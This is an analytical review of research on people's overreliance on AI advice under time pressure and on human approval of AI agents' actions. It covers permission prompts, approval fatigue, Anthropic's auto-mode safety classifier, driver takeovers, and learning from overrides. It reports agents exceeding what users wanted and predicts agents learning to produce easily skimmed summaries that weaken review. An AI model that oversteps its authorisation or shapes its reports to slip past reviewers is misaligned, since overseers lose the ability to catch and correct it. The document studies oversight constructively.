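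Shaw and Nave also conclude that a correct AI buffers people against time pressure. In their combined data, however, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both when people had no chatbot and when they had access to a correct one. Access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy with and without time pressure, but by the same amount. When the chatbot was correct, time pressure lowered accuracy less among people who used it at least twice (from 80.0% to 71.3%) than among those who used it once or never (from 51.5% to 34.0%). But participants chose how often to consult it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

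### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer increase in overreliance. Its 316 participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, and others had to answer before they saw it. Half of the participants worked with on-screen timers, including a 60-second countdown for each alien, though they were allowed to go over it.

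| | Score, no timer → timer | Seconds per alien | Agreed with inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice from the start | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Overreliance rose by 18 points when the advice came first (p = 0.008). The 8-point rise when people answered first could be due to chance.

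When the advice was shown first, overreliance rose by 18 points, but the score fell by only three. Only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so the extra overreliance affects about 7% of answers, and an inferior medicine still earned half a point. This would lower the score by about five points at most, and people who accept more advice also gain whenever it is right.

Some of the increase may not be reliance on the AI. Participants who had advice from the start didn't give an answer before seeing it, so someone who overlooked the best medicine and independently chose the inferior one would still count as following the AI. Hurried people probably made this mistake more often, since participants without AI scored 15 points lower with the timers.

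In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown from the start was only slightly higher in the timed blocks, at 56% compared with 51% (p = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it was removed, which made the timed and untimed blocks more alike.

### Why time limits can raise or lower reliance

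Older experiments on automation also seem to conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008) as evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on automation, and Rieger and Manzey (2020) as evidence that it makes them depend less.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* supports the first view. Participants used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task, and those under time pressure depended on it more. This helped when the aid was highly reliable and hurt when it was not, as the accuracy formula predicts. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better.

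Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* mainly reports results on accuracy from participants who screened X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds each. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, time pressure reduced accuracy with or without the aid, but when it came afterwards, only people without the aid became less accurate. If hurried people had relied more on the highly reliable aid, it should have protected their accuracy. Their lower accuracy when the advice came first therefore suggests that they did not, though this evidence is indirect and weaker than a measured fall in reliance.

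One explanation for greater reliance is that checking advice takes time. In Swaroop and colleagues' task, people could quickly confirm that a recommended medicine was acceptable, but had to work through the other rules to see whether there was a better one. A deadline would make them skip the second step. In an experiment with medical X-rays, people with an automated aid also searched the images less when they were short of time.

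*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again with no time limit. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. Nobody could check the verdict against the faces, so differences in checking cannot explain these results.

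Hua and colleagues attribute this to weaker first answers. People who had seen the faces only briefly made more mistakes, so their answers differed more often from those of an accurate system, which gave them more chances to switch. People who described their first answer as a guess also switched to the system's verdict more often, in about 30% of trials, compared with about 7% for those who felt certain. These rates were nearly the same whether the system was right or wrong.

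Shorter viewing times did not significantly increase how often people accepted the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, which is too few to rule out an increase. When the system was wrong, its verdicts lowered people's accuracy by 44% of the initial level after the shortest view and by 31% after the longest.

Another explanation is the order of events, because people short of time tend to stay with whatever came first. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, contrast two earlier experiments that fit this pattern. Rastogi and colleagues showed the AI's prediction at the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after people had given their own answer, and people with more time accepted it more often. In the drift-diffusion model, both results could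 come from an initial lean that people need time to overcome, towards the advice in the first experiment and towards their own answer in the second.

This would also explain why Swaroop and colleagues found a larger increase when the advice came first. Someone asked to approve an AI agent's action likewise sees the proposal before forming their own judgment.

Order alone does not explain the results, since Hua and colleagues showed the advice second and people still switched more. But they limited only the time for looking at the faces, and people could then consider the advice for as long as they wanted. Having less time to form their own view may make the advice more attractive to people, whereas having less time to consider the advice gives them less opportunity to act on it. Cao's results support the second effect more consistently than the first, because shortening the time before people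 gave their own answer did not reliably increase reliance on the advice.

Shaw and Nave gave participants 30 seconds to solve the puzzle, including any time spent asking the chatbot and reading its reply. Participants may not have had enough time to get advice, which may be why they did not rely on the chatbot more.

In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, 35 surgeons and other medical providers listened to simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The AI's recommendations appeared when each report ended, and participants had 30 seconds from then to answer. In 134 of 408 decisions, they answered and moved on before seeing the recommendation.

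Providers' odds of making a correct decision were still 1.8 times as high when they had the recommendations and a summary of the patient's condition as when they had no AI. Following advice can explain only part of this, because just 15 decisions changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, and 2 changed from right to wrong after an incorrect one. All the providers worked under a time limit, so the experiment shows that AI support can help people in a hurry, but not whether hurry makes them rely on it more.

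### Higher stakes and longer decisions

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that people relied on bad AI advice more when more depended on the decision. Johnson had predicted the opposite, which is what we would expect if overreliance came mainly from carelessness. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. About half learned that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus. The others learned that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

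People in the high-stakes group took longer over their AI-aided decisions than those in the low-stakes group, but agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses more often. In cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the high-stakes group kept their own answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and the sample was small.

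In the low-stakes group, a decision one standard deviation slower had about three times the odds of sticking with a correct first answer despite wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the estimated link between decision time and resistance to wrong advice was almost exactly zero. This implies only that extra time stopped helping, though Johnson reads it as a shift towards deferring to the AI with longer deliberation. Participants also chose how long to take, so the link may reflect which cases they found difficult. Johnson suggests that people who could not verify their own diagnosis may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

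In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Johnson's participants also had money at stake, but received no feedback during the main task. Feedback may therefore explain the higher rejection rate, by showing people that the AI could sound confident and still be wrong, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

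### Advice on questions without a correct answer

Nearly all of these tasks have a correct answer, so the researchers could distinguish overreliance from good use of advice. This is harder for value judgments, many of which have no correct answer. If an AI recommends one of two chatbot answers and a hurried rater switches to it, an experimenter can measure the switch but has no basis for counting it as an error.

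The argument for averaging a person's judgment with an AI's is also weaker when the task is to choose between two chatbot answers. Two estimates of the share of tumor cells are estimates of the same number, so their errors can cancel out. But an AI's preference between two answers is not a second measurement of what the rater values. Seeing it may help her notice something she had missed, or she may just adopt it to avoid the effort of deciding. A surgeon in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment distrusted the AI's recommendations partly because "many of these decisions are based on values and not data".

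As with moral dilemmas, the test is which answer people later stand by. Experimenters could randomly assign both the advice and the deadline, then ask the same people again without the recommendation. Most people should keep their answer if they followed the advice because it reminded them of something that mattered to them, but many should switch to the answer they would have given alone if they followed it only to save time.

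## What happens when people approve AI agents' actions

A developer who gets a permission prompt from an AI agent only has to allow or refuse an action the agent has already chosen, whereas a doctor who sees an AI's recommendation still has to give her own answer. Refusing usually means more work for the developer, while one click on "allow" lets the task continue.

### What a user has to know to judge a prompt

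According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command that the agent is about to run, which gives users less information than a preview of the changes or a plan in plain language would. The command is often a single line of code.

Users often can't tell from a command's text what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it allows whatever code the setup.py script contains. To judge the request, the user would have to read the script.

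Sometimes neither the command nor the code contains the fact a person needs to judge an action. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The command seemed to match the request, so the user could have noticed a problem only by checking whose job it was.

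Users can't count on catching such mistakes when they review the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code it writes.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

The most direct evidence on how people respond to these prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The command could not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the prompts.

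Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and did equally well in short and long sessions.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

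The drop may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. Testers who approve everything without reading probably get through more prompts, so they may make up a larger share of those who had already seen 50 prompts. The early cooperation experiments had a similar problem, because people who decided quickly differed from the rest in how much they gave.

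The testers had no deadline, so the study is mainly evidence about repetition and inattention. They may still have hurried because each prompt held up their work, but Anthropic doesn't report how long they took to answer.

The testers also had little to lose, because the files weren't theirs. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant in a laboratory study who put less effort into checking an agent's work because the tasks felt low-stakes. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, but higher stakes evidently don't guarantee more care. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

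Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It doesn't list the planted commands, and if they happened to suit the classifier, the 89% is inflated. The choice of commands is less likely to explain why 86% of people approved them, unless the danger was clear only to experts.

It would have helped to show the testers the same command again, on its own, and ask whether they stood by their approval. Testers who had not read it the first time would probably have changed their minds, but those who had read it without understanding it would have approved it again, and more time with the prompt would not have helped them.

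### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. The company thinks this suggests that many people click without reading, although it accepts that most requests are probably safe. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

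Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users know best what they want, so they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how much attention they pay, but it suggests that people who approve nearly every command are willing to refuse when they have a view.

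The 97% also leaves out requests that users no longer see. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and linked 105 to failures of user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to their files. Some reports fell into both groups. These counts don't measure how often user review fails.

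### How much an approval reduces the risk

An approval is useful evidence only if people approve dangerous requests less often than safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{safe})}$$

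An approval multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by the last fraction. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 86.4% of the dangerous requests. Users approve 97% of all requests, so if nearly all requests are safe, they approve about 97% of the safe ones. The fraction is then 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and users approve about 970, including between eight and nine of the dangerous ones. About 0.9% of the approved requests are then dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests. A refusal is more informative, because about 4.5% of the roughly 30 refused requests are dangerous.

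| Who decides | Dangerous requests allowed | Safe requests allowed | Approval multiplies the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all sessions | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Classifier, planted commands | 11% | 99.6% | 0.11 |
| Classifier, real cases of agents overstepping | 17% | 99.6% | 0.17 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because each row combines figures from different groups. The 86.4% comes from paid testers, and the 97% from people using Claude Code for their own purposes. The classifier's last two figures come from an earlier test on Anthropic staff. If the Claude Code users refused half of the dangerous requests, their approval would multiply the odds that a request is dangerous by about 0.52. But as long as people approve most dangerous requests, their approval can't reduce those odds by much, however rare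 danger is.

### How people ration their attention

Click data don't show why people approve requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

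The interviews provide some evidence that people review agents' work less carefully when short of time. One person with three hours to deliver a piece of work said "I'm not going to read anything"; they would test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. In the survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

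People also try to save their attention for risky requests. About 77% said they looked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it depends on people recognizing the risk at a glance, so it would not help with `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet and other outside services (36%). Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could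 easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. People who know about incidents may also be more candid about their own habits, which could explain some of the gap.

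Wu and colleagues dropped 251 responses from their survey because people had finished too quickly. This is usually a sensible way to screen out careless answers and bots. But if some of those responses came from real developers who also rush through permission prompts, the survey understates how common such rushing is.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents mostly before and after the agents do their work. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked, possibly because they mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

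The reviewers relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. On unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to spot mistakes, they often just trusted the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because nobody could read everything the agents produced.

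Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts from 12 everyday users of AI, who checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the system had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards. One said a busy person might not realize it was happening. If so, surveys in which people report how carefully they review will miss some of the lapses.

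### Checking without finding the error

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

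In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks, but these extra steps often could not have exposed the error. In one task, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it immediately. Participants produced evidence of the error in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant.

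People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that more time would have helped them catch the errors they missed, because they chose their own pace and anyone who found an error also needed time to fix it.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success is enough to make people less careful.

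These participants were accepting finished work, which gave them more to examine than a permission prompt does. Their confidence suggests that users may not be reliable judges of whether they have checked enough. Better displays alone may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned review screen made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

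### More oversight than people can do

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people fail at reviewing agents' actions because the work is too much for them. Users must keep up with a stream of information, finish their own task, and judge each action as an expert would, anticipating what could go wrong.

The argument also draws on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. On this view, people who use agents for a long time get worse at overseeing them, and a break would restore their attention but not their skills.

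If a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking 200 approval requests takes 100 minutes. If 1% of the requests are dangerous and the user never misses one, they find one for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If only one in a thousand is dangerous, finding one takes more than eight hours. Skipping the checks may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a deleted file that the user can restore from a backup, but not when a mistake could destroy a company's main database.

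Wu and colleagues' survey partly supports the argument. Of the 203 developers, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, but 83% also said agents reduced their workload.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs permission to act. It adds that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the objection some support. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Users of real agents rarely get such clear feedback, because the consequences of a bad approval may appear much later, or users may never notice them.

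According to the paper, better explanations and records would help, but they may not solve the problem because tired people may not read them. Consistent with this, 42% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes skip the agent's reasoning.

The paper also warns that if developers count every approval as a success in training, including careless ones, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. This is a prediction rather than an observed result. Salerno and colleagues have a related concern about systems that learn from past approvals which requests to allow automatically. A user who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry. If people approve dangerous requests nearly as often as safe ones, their approvals provide little information about which requests are safe.

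### Letting a classifier decide

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on these plans. Anthropic's earlier account explains how this "auto mode" works in Claude Code:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder.
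2. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to allow them, and blocks them if in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks an action, a slower step reasons about whether it is dangerous and whether the user authorized it.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

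The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A careful user would have known what they meant, though the classifier is better than most people at detecting a dangerous command.

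In the experiment with planted commands, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. But the commands were unrelated to the testers' goals, so knowing what they wanted gave the testers little advantage.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people working on important systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves. That would make serious harm more common in manual sessions even if both methods were equally good at preventing it. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so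 they are not overall rates of harm.

Human approval did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

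The people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreaches, the automated reviewer about 54% and the people with rules about 40%. The experiment was too small to establish whether the first two differ. The rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the overreaches they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group.

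People in Yan's experiment refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because their task was easier. They saw at most 18 prompts, all describing everyday actions, and more than a third of the actions were overreaches. Someone who has just seen two bad requests has a reason to read the next one, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Approval may work much better when prompts are few and problems are common, but Yan did not vary the number of prompts or the share of overreaches.

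In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice assumes they will be more careful with a few important requests than its testers were with one important request among dozens. Anthropic has also reduced the number of prompts by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that this cut prompts by 84%, but this does not show whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

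Some users have already changed how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users in the study were more likely to let the agent act without approval, but they also interrupted it more often.

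## Overrides made in seconds and what systems learn from them

A permission prompt at least halts the agent and shows the user where to look. Someone who overrides a running system often has to notice the problem unprompted, understand the situation, decide what to do and act, all while the system carries on. Researchers who study automated driving have timed these steps, because a car that reaches the limits of its automation must return control to a driver who may be reading or playing a game.

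### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the car's request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

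Drivers partly adjust how quickly they take over to the time they have. They took over in 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In direct comparisons, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers who had already taken over once were one second faster. Nearly all of these studies used simulators.

These figures show when drivers act, but drivers may act before they understand what is happening. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people in a simulator and recorded when 90% of the most distracted drivers had completed each step of the takeover.

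| What the driver had done | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

Many of these drivers therefore controlled the car for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. The times are longer than the 2.72-second average partly because they cover nine in ten drivers, including slow ones.

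Drivers need more than a glance to understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the final scene. People's accuracy in placing the other cars stopped improving at video lengths of 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

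### Taking over in time and still crashing

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) examined whether drivers took over well. Participants in a simulator had been reading for about six minutes when the text stopped. Two seconds later, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle, which triggered the request to take over. Participants had eight seconds before they would reach the stationary vehicle, and two faster cars were approaching in the lane they might swerve into. The first of them entered the participants' blind spot three seconds after the request.

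Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 (44%) hit another vehicle, mostly the first of the fast cars. Eight seconds is about three times the average takeover time, so it would have seemed like plenty of time judging by the average alone. But the researchers chose a scenario in which roughly half of drivers crash, so the 44% doesn't estimate how often takeovers fail on the road.

After the drive, participants marked on a diagram which vehicles they had noticed and how fast each was going. Those who had crashed did worse (p = 0.04), which fits the idea that they acted without understanding the scene. The crash itself may also have impaired their memory of the scene. Schnebelen and colleagues gave everyone the same eight seconds, so their experiment can't show how many crashes more time would have prevented.

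Of the 63 drivers who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lanes only after both fast cars had passed. Braking gave them more time, so they did not have to judge the gap between the two cars in a hurry.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much warning a car should give before a driver has to take over. In the studies that recommended a figure, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer. A warning based on the average would be too short for many drivers, because some take far longer than most. Liang and colleagues also advise against giving too much notice, since drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

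### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss by habit

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact, and doctors can override the warning by prescribing the drug anyway. Unlike drivers, who may override too late, doctors who see many unhelpful warnings may override too readily.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later checked patients' records and published guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

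| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Age of an elderly patient | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are so wide that an override rate is almost useless as a measure of care. In two of the intensive-care studies, both begun in mid-2016, doctors overrode about 87% and 92% of the interaction alerts. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. The alerts may have differed, or the reviewers may have applied different standards. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with one another, but their verdicts could still be wrong.

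An appropriate override can still be careless. If a warning is irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses it unread makes the same choice as one who has checked the patient's history. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding warnings were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Either reason may reflect a considered judgment or may have been the quickest option to click.

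Very short response times can help identify automatic overrides, although response times are usually a poor guide to how carefully someone has thought. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* treats dismissing an alert within one second as a likely sign of automatic behavior, because the doctor could hardly have taken in the clinical information.

Repetition probably explains more of this than deadlines do. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss important alerts. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

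Filtering out unimportant alerts does not solve the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant ones. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Prescribers who overrode less often may have done better.

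### The report of 20-second checks on military targets

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had been using Lavender, an AI-based system, to identify targets for assassination in the war in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). In an excerpt in Longreads (2024) about the early part of the war, one source said they would normally spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the excerpt, officers did not have to check why the system had selected someone or examine the underlying intelligence.

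The army disputes this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law.

The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice, and it does not show how long other officers took. In its reply, the army described what its analysts have to do, not what they did. Both accounts could be true if some people did not follow the rule.

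If the source's account is accurate, the lack of time was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male can't reveal that the system has mistaken a civilian man for a fighter, even if the officer spends five minutes on the check. To catch that mistake, the officer would need access to the evidence, a duty to examine it, and enough time to do so.

### How an override becomes a training label

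Developers can also train systems on people's overrides. They can have the system imitate what the person did after taking over. They can also treat an override as a penalty for what the system was doing, and the absence of an override as a sign that its behavior was acceptable.

Both halves of the second method can mislead. A driver may take over because she wants to leave the motorway, not because the car is driving badly. A person who doesn't intervene may approve, but she may also be looking at her phone or not have reacted yet.

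Suppose a car makes 20 decisions a second. It begins to drift towards a parked vehicle, and the driver brakes 0.8 seconds later, after the car has made another 20 × 0.8 = 16 decisions. If the learning system penalizes only the decision in progress when she brakes, it penalizes one made 16 steps after the mistake. The car may already have started to steer back by then, in which case the system learns to avoid the correction. The system also counts the original mistake and the next 15 decisions as approved, because the driver had not yet intervened.

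Collecting more overrides would not fix this. If drivers always react late, the blame always falls too late, so the error is a bias.

Hospitals face a similar problem if their software learns from dismissed alerts. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes systems that learn each prescriber's responses and use them to decide which alerts to suppress. Suppose that doctors override 60 of 100 alerts and that 68.2% of those overrides are appropriate, as in the primary care study. Then about 41 of the dismissed alerts were safe to ignore and 19 were not. Software that labeled every dismissed alert a false alarm would be wrong about nearly a third of them, and each error would lead it to show fewer warnings. Doctors could not correct the mistake by accepting an alert that the software no longer showed.

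### Spreading the blame over earlier decisions

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone addressed delayed feedback in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), which introduced the TAMER method. A person watches a system and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. TAMER learns to predict these signals for each action in each situation, then chooses the action it predicts the person will approve of most.

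When a system acts too fast for people to respond to each decision, TAMER divides every signal among several earlier decisions, according to how likely each is to have prompted it. If $f(x)$ describes how likely a reaction delay of $x$ seconds is, and each decision lasts $\Delta$ seconds, the decision $k$ steps back receives the share

$$c_k = \int_{k\Delta}^{(k+1)\Delta} f(x)\,dx$$

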